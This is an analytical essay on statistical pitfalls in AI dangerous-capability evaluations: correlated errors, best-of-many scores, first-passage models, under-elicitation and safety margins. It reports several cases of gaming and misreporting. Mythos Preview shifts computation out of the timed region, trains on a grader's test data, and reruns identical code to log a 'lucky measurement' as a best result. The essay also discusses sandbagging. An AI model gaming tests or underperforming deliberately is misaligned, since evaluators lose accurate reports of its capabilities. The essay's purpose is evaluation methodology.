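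Different models that take the same test also share error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of the difference between the scores of two models of similar ability is about equal to the variance of one model's score. If the models' errors were independent, the variance of the difference would be twice as large, so the rule implies that their errors have a correlation of about 0.5.

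Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, give a formula for readings that are all equally correlated. In the notation used here, the chance of at least one false trigger is

*1 − E[Φ((d − √ρ · Z) / √(1 − ρ))ᴷ]*,

where *Z* is a standard normal variable that represents the shared error and *E* is the average over its possible values. Once the shared error has a particular value, the remaining errors are independent and the earlier formula applies. The average then accounts for not knowing that value. For ten looks it gives these results:

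| Distance below the line | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Fully shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| 2 standard errors | 21% | 13% | 2.3% |
| 3 standard errors | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.13% |

A correlation of 0.5 between errors noticeably reduces the chance of a false trigger when the model is close to the line, but hardly changes it when the model is three standard errors below. When there are very many tests, though, a correction that treats them as independent can be much too strict. Das and Bhandari simulated 10,000 tests at a time with the line set for an overall error rate of 5%. The actual rate was 4.9% with independent errors but only 1.2% with a correlation of 0.5.

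Shared error makes false triggers rarer without reducing the average number of false readings. If a model is two standard errors below the threshold, ten tests produce 0.23 false readings on average, whatever the correlation between their errors. Among developers that get at least one false reading, the average number is 1.1 if the errors are independent, 1.7 if their correlation is 0.5, and ten if the error is fully shared. A developer can usually catch a lone false reading by rerunning the test, but a rerun will repeat a false reading that comes from the tasks.

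Readings with shared error can also accumulate across models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the virology planning task. Including the four earlier models, four of the five scores are above the 0.80 line. But all five come from the same task, so any peculiarity in how it was written or graded may have affected all of them. They are considerably weaker evidence than five readings on different tasks.

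### Scores that are the best of many attempts

A developer can also test a model many times and publish only the best score. The best of ten attempts reaches the threshold whenever at least one of them does, so a best-of-ten score carries the same risk of a false trigger as ten separate tests. If the model's true score is two standard deviations below the threshold, the best of ten independent attempts reaches it 21% of the time, and the best of 100 does so 90% of the time. The standard deviation here is that of a single attempt, which is larger than the standard error of an average.

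The size of the upward shift follows from the distribution of the maximum. The best of *n* independent normal errors is below *x* standard deviations only if all *n* are, which has probability *Φ(x)ⁿ*. The expected maximum is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 attempts, 2.0 for 30 and 2.5 for 100. If two developers had identical models and one made 10 attempts while the other made 100, their best scores would differ by about one standard deviation on average. Under a normal distribution, the expected best score rises without limit as attempts are added, whereas an average only becomes more precise.

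Anthropic reported the best of 30 trials of Opus 4.6 on some tests, including a forecasting task where a lower error is better. On the medium version, the threshold was an error of 5.8, and only one of the 30 trials got below it, with 5.76. If the model's real rate of crossing is one trial in 30, testing it again in the same way would produce no crossing in about 36% of sets of 30 trials.

Anthropic also reports the best result on the code-speedup task mentioned earlier, known as the kernel task. The Mythos Preview card gives the best speedup on the hard version with the standard scaffold:

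| Model | Best speedup |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 252× |
| Opus 4.6 | 190× |
| Mythos Preview | 399× |

Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. By this measure, Opus 4.5 passed the eight-hour mark but its successor, Opus 4.6, did not. Yet the Opus 4.6 card, which plots the individual attempts, says Opus 4.6 performed substantially better on the task than earlier models. One exceptional attempt can put an earlier model ahead in this way.

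The result for Mythos Preview is well above the line, but a typical attempt could still fall below it. Suppose this result was also the best of 30 attempts, with a standard deviation equal to 20% of their mean. The mean would then be about 284×, below the 40-hour line. Anthropic did not base its decision about Mythos Preview on these scores, and it stopped running the tests for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had exceeded the highest human results on many of them.

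### Why the best attempt may still be the right measure

A capability threshold concerns what somebody could do with a model, and an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success. If a model writes a working exploit in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, so an average score of 1% can make the model look safer than it is. The formula is again *1 − (1 − p)ᴷ*, but *p* is now a real success rate instead of an error rate.

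This is close to what happened with Opus 4.6 and the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, the model turned known flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. The UK AI Security Institute counts success in a similar way on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 linked steps. The newsletter article *How good is Mythos?* explains that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which meant finishing all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. A rounding error in the score could not produce a completed run.

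Wang argues that one success can be enough when guessing has almost no chance of working. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one. He adds that after the first surprising success, once models solve some of the problems in a test, the ordinary rules about sample size apply again.

Using the best of 30 attempts also has a technical advantage, because crashes and formatting mistakes lower individual scores but rarely affect the highest one. Anthropic relied on this when it judged that gaps in its testing infrastructure did not change its overall picture of Opus 4.6. The best attempt is also the cautious choice for a test meant to show that a capability is absent, because the developer has better grounds for ruling the capability out if even that attempt falls short.

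I find these arguments convincing for cyberattacks and much weaker for biology.

An attacker can see at once whether an exploit works and discard the failures, but someone with thirty laboratory protocols can't check them that way, and a novice is especially unlikely to recognise the best one. In explaining its finding that Mythos 5.1 can't replace a world-leading specialist, Anthropic similarly says that the model tends to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. For a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones, the average attempt is a better guide to the model's usefulness than the best attempt.

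On the RNA design task, the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds is the best score among 57 human participants. The company compares it with the mean of a model's eight attempts, so one high score doesn't count as a crossing by itself. One of Mythos 5.1's attempts beat the top human prediction score, but a model exactly as good and as variable as the participants would have an 8 in 65 (12%) chance of producing the best of all 65 results.

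A best score therefore needs a stated number of attempts, and that number should match what the threshold assumes about an attacker's time and money. Otherwise, a developer could make almost any model with a nonzero success rate cross the threshold by paying for more attempts.

### Separating better elicitation from lucky measurement

A best score can rise because the model produced something better or because random measurement error raised the score. When the experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's best speedup on the kernel task from 190× to 427×, Anthropic took this as a sign that its usual tools were limiting the model's performance. If the faster program runs correctly, the gain is real, and anyone with the same scaffold could try to reproduce it.

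Luck in the measurement leaves nothing behind that a user could exploit. Suppose each score is the quality of the model's work plus a measurement error, both normal and independent, with standard deviations *σ_q* and *σ_m*. The best of *n* scores exceeds the average partly through quality and partly through error, and the expected share due to error is

*σ_m² / (σ_q² + σ_m²)*.

If the quality of the work and the measurement error have equal standard deviations, half of the apparent gain is luck. If the standard deviation of the quality is three times as large, a tenth of the gain is luck. The developer can estimate the share by timing the winning program again, because its quality will be the same but the measurement error will be new.

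Testing the best of many candidates again on fresh data greatly reduces false approvals. *ProxyGuard* (2026) simulates this for methods of releasing data, with 20 candidates and a permitted error rate of 5%. Choosing and approving the most promising candidate on the same data led to false approvals in 43% of trials. Approving it on held-out data reduced the figure to 3%.

Using the best score from repeated attempts also favours attempts that cheat. In the tests of Mythos Preview, the model moved computation out of the part of a program that the grader timed, and in the forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the trials that failed its checks and had people review every trial with a top score. This kind of review can catch forbidden shortcuts, but it would not reveal that a legitimate program scored well by chance.

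Mythos Preview produced a clear example of such luck during ordinary work at Anthropic. A user had asked it to make some code faster. After it had finished optimising, the model timed identical code in about 160 more experiments to try to get a better result. Its notes described this as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". Anthropic reports that the notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

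The recorded time was about two standard deviations better than the median. Chance easily explains this, because the best of 160 normal errors should be about 2.7 standard deviations from the median. The improvement was only 1.4%. That is enough to decide a close result, but far too small to explain the gap between 190× and 427× if timings on the kernel task are similarly steady. A model that can time its own work during a test can also take many more measurements than the testers planned, and the testers may not know how many attempts it made to get its best score. Timing the final program in a fixed number of new runs, outside the model's control, removes that advantage.

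## When a rising capability first appears to cross

So far we have assumed that the true capability level is fixed. In practice, capabilities rise from one model to the next, so eventually a developer gets a score above the threshold and has to judge whether the capability has really crossed it. Mathematicians have a well-developed theory of when a random process first reaches a given level, but it describes quantities that themselves move at random, such as share prices. The randomness in evaluation scores comes from measurement rather than from the capability itself, and this changes most of the answers.

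### Random walks and the reflection principle

A random walk moves up or down by a random amount at each step. Redner (2022), in *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, gives the example of an investor who buys a share for 100 dollars. The price rises or falls by one dollar every day, and the investor sells if it reaches 200 dollars and loses everything if it reaches zero. The price starts halfway between these two limits, so it is equally likely to reach either one first, and Redner's formula gives an average wait of 10,000 days before it does. The wait is long because the ups and downs mostly cancel. After *n* steps, the price has typically moved by only about *√n* dollars, so it needs about 100² steps to move by 100 dollars.

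The chance that a random walk reaches a level within a given time follows from a symmetry called the reflection principle. A walk that starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability has 16 equally likely paths over four steps. Five of them end at +2 or higher. Every path that ends above +2 has a mirror image that follows it until it first reaches +2, then makes the opposite moves and ends below +2. Only up-up-up-up ends above +2, and its mirror image is up-up-down-down. The walk therefore reaches +2 within four steps in 6 cases out of 16.

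The same argument works for a process that moves continuously and has no drift, meaning no tendency to rise or fall. Let *a* be the distance to the level and *s* the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the movement over one unit of time. The chance of reaching the level by time *t* is then twice the chance of being above it at time *t*:

*P(T ≤ t) = 2 · [1 − Φ(a / (s√t))]*.

Here *T* is the first-passage time. If the level is four units away, the volatility is one unit and 16 units of time pass, the process has a 16% chance of ending above the level but a 32% chance of having touched it at some point.

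Redner shows that a process without drift is certain to reach the level eventually, but that the average time it takes is infinite. The average is infinite because some waits are very long. In the example just given, half of all such processes arrive within about 35 units of time, but about a tenth still haven't arrived after 1,000.

### Drift towards the line and away from it

AI capabilities tend to rise, so a process with upward drift is a better starting point. If the process rises by *m* per unit of time on average, its first-passage time follows the inverse Gaussian distribution. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, give the density for a process that falls to zero. For one that rises to a line, it is

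*f(t) = a / (s√(2πt³)) · exp(−(a − mt)² / (2s²t))*.

The mean crossing time is *a/m*, the distance divided by the speed, and the variance is *a·s²/m³*. Tweedie (1957), in *Statistical Properties of Inverse Gaussian Distributions. I*, described the distribution by its mean and a measure of precision, which here equals *a²/s²*. Researchers have applied the distribution to very different problems. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026) uses it for particles that drift towards a receiver. Lee and Whitmore mention a model of strikes in which the gap between management and labour fluctuates until it closes and the strike ends.

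With a distance of 4, a drift of 0.5 and a volatility of 1, the average wait is 8 units of time and the standard deviation is 5.7. Half of these processes reach the threshold within about 6.4 units, but the distribution has a long right tail, and 4% take more than 20. Halving the drift doubles the average wait and nearly triples the standard deviation, to 16.

If the drift is downward, the process may never reach the line. The chance that it ever does is

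*exp(−2a|m| / s²)*,

where *|m|* is the size of the drift. Lee and Whitmore use this result for patients whose disease never reaches its endpoint because a treatment has cured them. A process that starts 4 units below the line and falls by 0.5 per unit of time, with a volatility of 1, has a 1.8% chance of ever reaching it. Downward drift could occur in AI if a developer removed more dangerous knowledge from the training data with each new model.

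### Overshoot and checking at intervals

These formulas assume continuous observation. Developers test only occasionally, so a process can cross the threshold and fall back between tests. *First detection of threshold crossing events under intermittent sensing* (2021) therefore distinguishes the first passage from the first detection. The two sometimes coincide, but if the first passage goes unnoticed, detection comes later.

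When a check does find the process above the line, the process has usually gone some way past it. This excess is the overshoot. Siegmund (1979), in *Corrected diffusion approximations in certain random walk problems*, used it to correct the continuous formulas, and found that the corrected versions can be much more accurate. In *Corrected Diffusion Approximations and Their Applications* (1983), he gives the correction a simple interpretation. One keeps the formula for continuous watching but moves the line further away by the average overshoot. For normally distributed steps and little drift, this is about 0.583 standard deviations of one step. If checks are *h* units of time apart, the shift is

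*0.583 · s · √h*.

Over 16 units of time, the process without drift has a 32% chance of touching the line but only about a 25% chance of being above it at one or more of 16 evenly spaced checks. With an upward drift of 0.5, the average wait until a check finds the process above the line is a little over 9 units, compared with 8 under continuous watching. With a downward drift, the chance of ever being found above the line falls from 1.8% to about 1.0%. Checking twice as often shrinks the shift from 0.58 to 0.41, so the results approach those for continuous watching as checks become more frequent.

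### Real movement and reading error

In all these examples, the quantity that moves at random is the one that matters. If the share touches 200 dollars for a single day, the investor can sell it at that price, whatever happens the next day. But a model whose score reaches the trigger line because the tasks happened to suit it is no more capable than before. In evaluation, much of the variation in scores is measurement error, so the first score above the line isn't the true crossing.

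Lee and Whitmore make a related distinction between a parent process, which researchers usually can't observe, and a marker that changes along with it. For AIDS, the parent process is the patient's underlying health, and the marker might be the CD4 count, the number of a certain type of immune cell in the blood. For a laser, the marker might be the current it needs. In both cases researchers eventually see the endpoint, when the patient dies or the laser fails, and can check the marker against it. A developer has only the marker, unless somebody uses the capability to cause harm.

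Real movement also accumulates over time, unlike reading error. In a random walk, every shock stays in the process, so uncertainty about its future level grows with the square root of time. An independent reading error affects only one reading, so each reading stays about one standard error from the true level, however many came before.

Some of the variation in scores between models may reflect real differences in ability. Two training runs with the same design can produce models of different ability, and a new model can be worse at a particular task than its predecessor. A model whose ability is above the threshold has really crossed it, even if its successor falls back below. Testing the same model again on new tasks helps to distinguish real differences from measurement error.

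### A capability that reaches the line at look 8

Suppose the trigger line is at the threshold and a capability starts four standard errors below it. The true level rises by half a standard error per look, so it is 3.5 below at look 1 and exactly at the line at look 8. The developer acts on the first reading at or above the line, and the errors are normal and independent. At look *k*, the true level is *4 − 0.5k* standard errors below the line, so the chance of no trigger up to and including look *K* is

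*Φ(3.5) · Φ(3) · Φ(2.5) · … · Φ(4 − 0.5K)*.

This is the calculation for a fixed true level, except that the chance of a trigger now changes at every look.

| Look | True level relative to the line, in standard errors | Chance that this reading reaches the line | Chance that the first trigger comes here | Chance of a trigger by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −3.5 to −2.5 | at most 0.6% each | 0.8% | 0.8% |
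| 4 | −2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 6 | −1.0 | 16% | 14% | 24% |
| 7 | −0.5 | 31% | 23% | 47% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 26% | 74% |
| 9 | +0.5 | 69% | 18% | 92% |
| 10 | +1.0 | 84% | 7% | 99% |

The rule triggers before look 8 about 47% of the time, and all of these triggers are false because the capability is still below the threshold. Nearly all of them come at looks 5 to 7, when the true level is within 1.5 standard errors of the threshold. About 8% of the time, the rule still has not triggered after look 9, although the capability has been at or above the threshold for two looks.

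The first trigger comes at look 7.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 looks. If the capability itself had wandered, with the same drift and a volatility of one standard error per look, the standard deviation of the first-passage time would have been 5.7 looks. Reading error adds much less uncertainty to the timing than real wandering of the same size would, because it doesn't accumulate, but almost half of the triggers are wrong.

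If the developer looks twice as often over the same period, with a new and equally noisy reading each time, the chance of an early trigger rises from 47% to 79%. The original seven looks have a 53% chance of producing no false trigger. The eight added looks, taken when the true level is 3.75, 3.25 and so on down to 0.25 standard errors below the line, have only a 39% chance. Multiplying the two gives a 21% chance that none of the fifteen looks produces a false trigger. The last added look alone has a 40% chance of a false trigger, because the true level is then only a quarter of a standard error below the line.

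With four times as many looks as in the original example, early triggers rise to 97%. For a real random walk, extra checks can reveal a crossing sooner but can't cause a false trigger, because the first detection never comes before the first passage. With independent reading errors, every extra check made below the line can cause a false trigger, so the first trigger keeps moving earlier as looks are added. Doubling the number of looks moves it from look 7.5 on average to about look 6.6, but also cuts the chance that there is still no trigger after look 9 from 8% to about 1%.

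The result depends mainly on how far the true capability level rises between evaluations, measured in standard errors. Starting the evaluations further below the threshold makes hardly any difference, because evaluations that far below it almost never set off the trigger.

| Rise per look, in standard errors | Chance of a trigger before the true crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 79% |
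| 0.125 | 97% |

Halving a capability's growth rate therefore has the same effect as testing twice as often, because in both cases more tests take place while the true level is just below the threshold. Making each test more precise reduces early triggers. If the developer doubled the number of tasks in each test, the standard error would shrink by a factor of 1.4 and early triggers would fall to 31%, compared with 79% if they tested twice as often instead.

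Shared error changes these figures. If all the error came from one unrepresentative set of tasks, every reading would be wrong by the same amount, and an upward shift of one standard error would bring the trigger forward by two looks. The chance of an early trigger would be 31%. Doubling the number of looks would raise it to 40%, but no number of looks could raise it above 50%, because the tasks are as likely to be too hard as too easy. Tasks that are too hard delay the trigger, and the chance of still having no trigger after look 9 would be 31% instead of 8%.

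### Jumps, uneven growth and bounded scores

Real capabilities rise unevenly, rather than by exactly half a standard error per look. Each new model may be much better than the last, while snapshots or minor updates of one model may differ very little. In Anthropic's suite of small AI research projects, the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was almost five times the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, although reading error may explain part of the difference. The next table compares five paths that all start four standard errors below the line and reach it at look 8.

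| Path of the true level | Chance of a trigger before look 8 |
|---|---|
| Steady rise of 0.5 per look | 47% |
| Jumps of 1 at looks 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 33% |
| Jumps of 2 at looks 4 and 8 | 9% |
| Accelerating rise (distance covered grows with the square of time) | 21% |
| Slowing rise (the same curve in reverse) | 82% |

Large jumps reduce false triggers by shortening the time the true level spends just below the line, but only if the last jump before the crossing ends well below the line. A model that lands one standard error below the line and stays there for ten looks has the 82% risk of a false trigger calculated earlier for a fixed level. Large jumps also leave less warning before a real crossing, which is a reason for safety margins.

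The path makes a similar difference when growth is gradual. An accelerating capability spends less time in the region where false triggers are likely than a slowing one does. A developer that knows only the starting level and the average speed can't tell whether the risk of an early trigger is closer to 20% or 80%.

Part of this unevenness may come from measuring progress against the calendar. Lee and Whitmore distinguish calendar time from running time, which measures whatever drives the process. A car, for example, ages with its mileage as well as with the years. If a capability grows more steadily with training computation than with the date, a developer could space its evaluations by computation, and the model of a steady rise would fit better. This wouldn't help with improvements that come from new training methods or better tools.

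*Continuity correction for barrier options in jump-diffusion models* (2010) studies financial contracts that depend on whether a price touches a certain level. It finds that Siegmund's correction stays the same when the price makes occasional sudden jumps, provided that the price also fluctuates continuously between them. The true capability of a finished model with fixed weights can't rise above the threshold and fall back between two tests under the same conditions, so there is no hidden crossing to correct for. The correction makes more sense during training, when the capability changes continuously and testers measure it only occasionally.

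Test scores also have a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100%, so a steady gain in ability can't produce a steady rise in the score forever. A common assumption in test theory is that ability grows on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of solving a task. A small gain of *Δ* in log-odds raises a pass rate *p* by about *p(1 − p)Δ*. Dividing by the standard error from the choice of tasks and run-to-run variation gives the rise per look in standard errors:

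*Δ · √(N · p(1 − p))*.

For a given gain in ability, the rise in score, measured in standard errors, is largest when the model solves half the tasks. At a pass rate of 90%, it is only 60% as large, because the rise in score shrinks more than the standard error does. If ability gains raise the score on a 50-task test by 0.5 standard errors per evaluation near the middle of the scale, they raise it by only about 0.3 near 90%. By the normal approximation, the chance of an early trigger is then 47% for a line at 50% and about 71% for a line at 90%. A developer who has to set a line high on the scale can avoid this increase by choosing harder tasks, so that a model at the threshold solves about half of them.

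### The first year above 1.5 °C

Examples of an early trigger being checked later are hard to find in AI, but climate science has one. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Climate scientists assess this limit with 20-year averages, because natural variation can make a single year unusually warm or cool. One year's temperature corresponds to a reading, and the 20-year average is a good approximation of the true level, but nobody can calculate that average until years after the crossing.

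In 2024 the yearly average global temperature was more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels for the first time. In *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within...*, Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025) found that for five warming levels already passed, from 0.6 to 1.0 °C, the first single year above each level fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it. The five cases come from one temperature record, so they are weaker evidence than five separate trials would be. In climate model simulations, the first year above 1.5 °C fell within the corresponding 20-year period in all 26 models under the scenario closest to current policies, and in about 75% of them under the two scenarios with rapid emission cuts.

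Requiring the first warm year to fall within the 20-year period is an easier test than requiring it to come after the true crossing. Bevacqua and colleagues point out that the world reaches the warming level at about the midpoint of the period, ten years after it begins, so a first warm year could come almost ten years too early and still count as a success.

They also ran a simplified experiment that, like the running example, has a steadily rising mean with random variation around it. Recent warming has been 0.026 °C a year and the standard deviation of yearly temperatures about 0.084 °C, so the true level rises by 0.31 standard deviations per look. The formula from the running example then implies that the first year above a line comes before the trend reaches it roughly three times in four, and about two years early on average. It comes more than ten years early only about one time in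 a thousand. The first year above the line is therefore very good evidence that the trend will reach it within a decade, but poor evidence that it already has.

For 1.5 °C itself, the lead may be longer. Bevacqua and colleagues cite a best estimate of 1.31 °C for human-caused warming by 2023. At the current rate, this would reach 1.5 °C in about 2030, six years after the first year above the limit. The simple formula gives only about a 6% probability of a lead of six years or more. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, helped raise temperatures in 2023 and 2024. The estimate of 1.31 °C may also be too low, since its uncertainty range runs from 1.1 to 1.7 °C. Scientific American reports that warming fell back below the limit in 2025, to 1.47 °C from 1.6 °C in 2024, according to the European climate service Copernicus.

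The speed of the rise matters here, as in the running example. Bevacqua and colleagues calculate that if warming slowed to about 0.005 °C a year right after the first year above 1.5 °C, the chance that this year belonged to the 20-year period would fall from near certainty to about 50%. The same early reading can therefore be a timely warning or a false start, depending on what happens afterwards.

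A stricter rule tends to trigger later. Alex Cannon, a climate scientist at Environment and Climate Change Canada, studied runs of 12 consecutive months at or above 1.5 °C, such as the one the world completed in June 2024. One cool month breaks such a run, so it is harder to achieve than a yearly average above 1.5 °C. According to Eos' *We're About to Reach the Paris Agreement Limit, If We Haven't Already* (2025), Cannon found a 76% likelihood, in a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, that such a run would fall within the 20-year period. In most of the models, long-term warming passed 1.5 °C before the first such run.

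In the models, a run as early as 2024 would also be unusual. Cannon suggested that the models might lack recent influences on the climate, such as the 2022 Tonga eruption and new rules on shipping fuel, although another scientist told Eos that he expected these effects to be small. Such influences, like El Niño, warm many months in a row, so twelve consecutive warm months are much weaker evidence of a crossing than twelve independent readings would be.

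## Missed crossings, late detection and safety margins

A test can also fail to reveal a capability that has crossed the threshold. Suppose the trigger line is at the threshold and the readings have no shared error. A single reading then misses a model exactly at the line half the time. If the true level is *δ* standard errors above the line, the power of the test, meaning its chance of detecting the crossing, is

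*Φ(δ)*.

| True level above the line, in standard errors | Power of one reading | Same distance on a 50-task test | Same distance on a 400-task test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 4 points | 1 point |
| 1 | 84% | 7 points | 2.5 points |
| 1.64 | 95% | 12 points | 4 points |
| 2.33 | 99% | 16 points | 6 points |

Evaluations are much less likely to catch a model that has crossed the threshold if the developer has raised the trigger line to avoid false triggers. Suppose the line is 2.57 standard errors above the threshold, so that a model just below the threshold has a 5% chance of a false trigger in ten evaluations. A model one standard error above the threshold then has a 6% chance of setting off the trigger in one evaluation and a 45% chance over ten. A model would have to be 4.2 standard errors above the threshold, or about 30 percentage points on a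 50-task test, for one evaluation to catch it 95% of the time.

### How chance, gaps between tests and bias cause delay

Suppose a capability rises by 2 points a month and the developer tests it every six months, with the trigger set at the threshold. Each reading has a standard error of 5 points, and the errors are independent. The true crossing is equally likely at any time between two tests. Counting only readings after the crossing, the average detection delay is about four months. The wait for the next test averages three months. Measurement error adds about one more, because that test misses the crossing 17% of the time and the developer then waits another six months.

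Testing every three months would cut the average delay to 2.4 months. Halving the standard error would cut it only to 3.5 months, since most of the delay comes from the wait between tests.

If poor prompting also lowers every score by 10 points, the first test after the crossing misses it 74% of the time instead of 17%, and the average delay doubles to eight months. The scores still reach the line eventually because the capability keeps rising in this example, but a finished model doesn't improve in this way. If its true level is one standard error above the line and bias lowers its scores by three standard errors, each test has a 2.3% chance of detecting the crossing, and ten tests have a 21% chance. Any detection would depend on random error pushing a score up, so averaging the ten scores would leave almost no chance of detection.

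### Scores that understate what a model can do

Under-elicitation can be far larger than sampling error. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw in software. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the original test. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt each, and all of them when it could try several times. If the threshold had been 50%, the original score would have been 45 percentage points below it, a larger gap than any plausible sampling error.

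Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo also depend heavily on the set-up. Bjarnason and colleagues found a 29-point gap between two scaffolds for Devstral-2. That is about four standard errors on a 50-task test, or more than a year of progress at 2 points a month. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than the model version did.

More computation at test time can also raise scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used larger token budgets, condensed the earlier parts of long runs and let models resubmit answers. It used only one scaffold and no elaborate search methods, so it describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computation can achieve. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical questions, rose little with extra computation. The models may have lacked the knowledge,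 the scaffold may have been a poor fit, or the automated grader may have stopped distinguishing between good answers. A score that stops rising therefore doesn't prove that testers have reached the model's limit.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can only put a lower bound on capability. But they accept that a weaker standard would in principle be enough for misuse, because testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could. That seems achievable against amateurs and much harder against states. Testers have advantages that outsiders usually lack, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose this advantage if somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

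Elicitation also improves after a test is over. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) allowed some headroom for the possibility that someone would modify or steal a model in the following months and make it more capable, but noted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. The company's first policy, from 2023, described what it would do if it discovered that it had under-elicited a model already in use. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, but expected that the safety margin would usually make a complete withdrawal unnecessary.

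A model that recognises a test might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools won't fix the low scores that result. Barnett and Thiergart note that training the model further on the tested tasks might bring out the hidden ability, but only where humans can supply good examples, which rules out abilities beyond those of any human.

Bias from poor prompting may stay fairly constant, so a developer can learn something about its size from earlier models. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, may be absent in weak models and appear only when a model is capable enough to recognise the test, which could be close to the threshold. A safety margin based on earlier models would then be too small.

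### A model of tests ordered by severity

A developer can also miss a crossing because it has too few tests of the most dangerous abilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places all tests on one scale of danger, *y*, from mild to severe. A model whose true danger level is *yₜ* fails every test above that level, and may go undetected even at levels it has reached because the tests are imperfect. The sensitivity function *r(y)* describes how well the tests cover each level, and the chance of a detection within a narrow band of width *dy* is about *r(y) · dy*. The developer estimates the model's danger level as the highest level that any test detects.

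To miss a crossing of the threshold *y\**, the tests must fail to detect anything in every band between *y\** and *yₜ*. Multiplying the probabilities for all these bands gives

*P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)*, with the integral running from *y\** to *yₜ*.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance of detecting the crossing is

*1 − exp(−k(yₜ − y\*))*.

The estimate has zero chance of catching a model exactly at the threshold, whereas an unbiased noisy reading would catch half of such models. Once a model is well up the scale, the estimate is on average about *1/k* below its true level. If danger rises by one unit per time step, detection is also late by about *1/k* steps on average.

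Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. Their results correspond to *k = 2* for a sensitive set of tests and *k = 0.5* for a weaker one. The average delay is 0.5 steps with the sensitive tests and 1.5 with the weaker ones. By the time the model reaches level 10, the chance that the crossing has been missed is a little under 0.1 with the weaker tests and almost zero with the sensitive ones.

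They then suppose that the developer lacks the resources to build harder tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The weaker tests now have a decent chance of detecting the crossing only between levels 5 and 6. Their chance of missing it rises from about 0.1 to *exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4)*, or about 0.4. For the sensitive tests, it rises from almost zero to about 0.1. If the threshold is beyond the point where sensitivity drops, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% for both sets of tests.

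The average delay with the weaker tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps when the harder tests disappear, because the average includes only detected crossings, and many that would have been detected late now go undetected. A developer that judged its tests by average delay could therefore think they had improved.

Bova and colleagues assume that test results carry over from one evaluation to the next, so repeating the same tests doesn't help much in their model. Only tests that a more capable AI system can newly reach provide new information. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near current capabilities and harder ones. Testing only near current capabilities leaves gaps in coverage at higher levels, while testing only around a distant threshold can fail to show that a system is approaching it. In their simulation of competition between companies, early investment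 keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but spending on new tests then falls and the estimates become badly wrong just after the threshold.

These probabilities illustrate the effect of gaps in testing and aren't forecasts. The paper considers results from METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, but can't readily turn them into values of *r(y)*. It also assumes that no test gives a false positive, and suggests relaxing this assumption as an extension.

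If tests could produce false positives, the highest detected level would no longer be a safe lower bound on the model's true level, because one faulty test could override all the others. Suppose tests above the true level produce false detections at a rate of 0.05 per unit of the scale. A model just below the threshold then has a 22% chance of a false trigger, because five units of harder tests each add to the risk. Adding more tests of severe capabilities would produce more false triggers.

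The developer could require two separate detections above the threshold. If detections are independent, this cuts the risk of a false trigger to about 3%. But with *k = 0.5* throughout, the chance that the developer still hasn't detected the crossing when the model reaches level 10 rises from 8% to 29%.

### How large a safety margin has to be

A safety margin lets the trigger come before the crossing. Suppose the true level rises by *g* points a month and the developer tests every *h* months. In the worst case, the true level crosses the threshold *L* just before a scheduled test. The previous test was almost *h* months earlier, when the true level was about *L − gh*. If bias lowers every reading by *b*, the reading from that previous test was on average about *L − gh − b*.

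For the earlier test to set off the trigger with a probability of 95%, its average reading must be 1.64 standard errors above the trigger line *c*. The margin is therefore

*L − c = gh + 1.64σ + b*.

With 2 points of growth a month, six months between tests and a standard error of 5 points, this gives a margin of 12 + 8.2, or about 20 points, before any allowance for bias. The true level passes the trigger line ten months before it reaches the threshold, so even an accurate reading can set off the trigger up to ten months early. A reading that is too high by chance can set it off even earlier. If the tests fall 12 and 6 months before the true level reaches the threshold, the first has a 22% chance of setting off the trigger.

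| Months between tests | Standard error | Allowance for bias | Margin | How early the true level passes the trigger line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 points | 0 | 20 points | 10 months |
| 3 | 5 points | 0 | 14 points | 7 months |
| 6 | 2.5 points | 0 | 16 points | 8 months |
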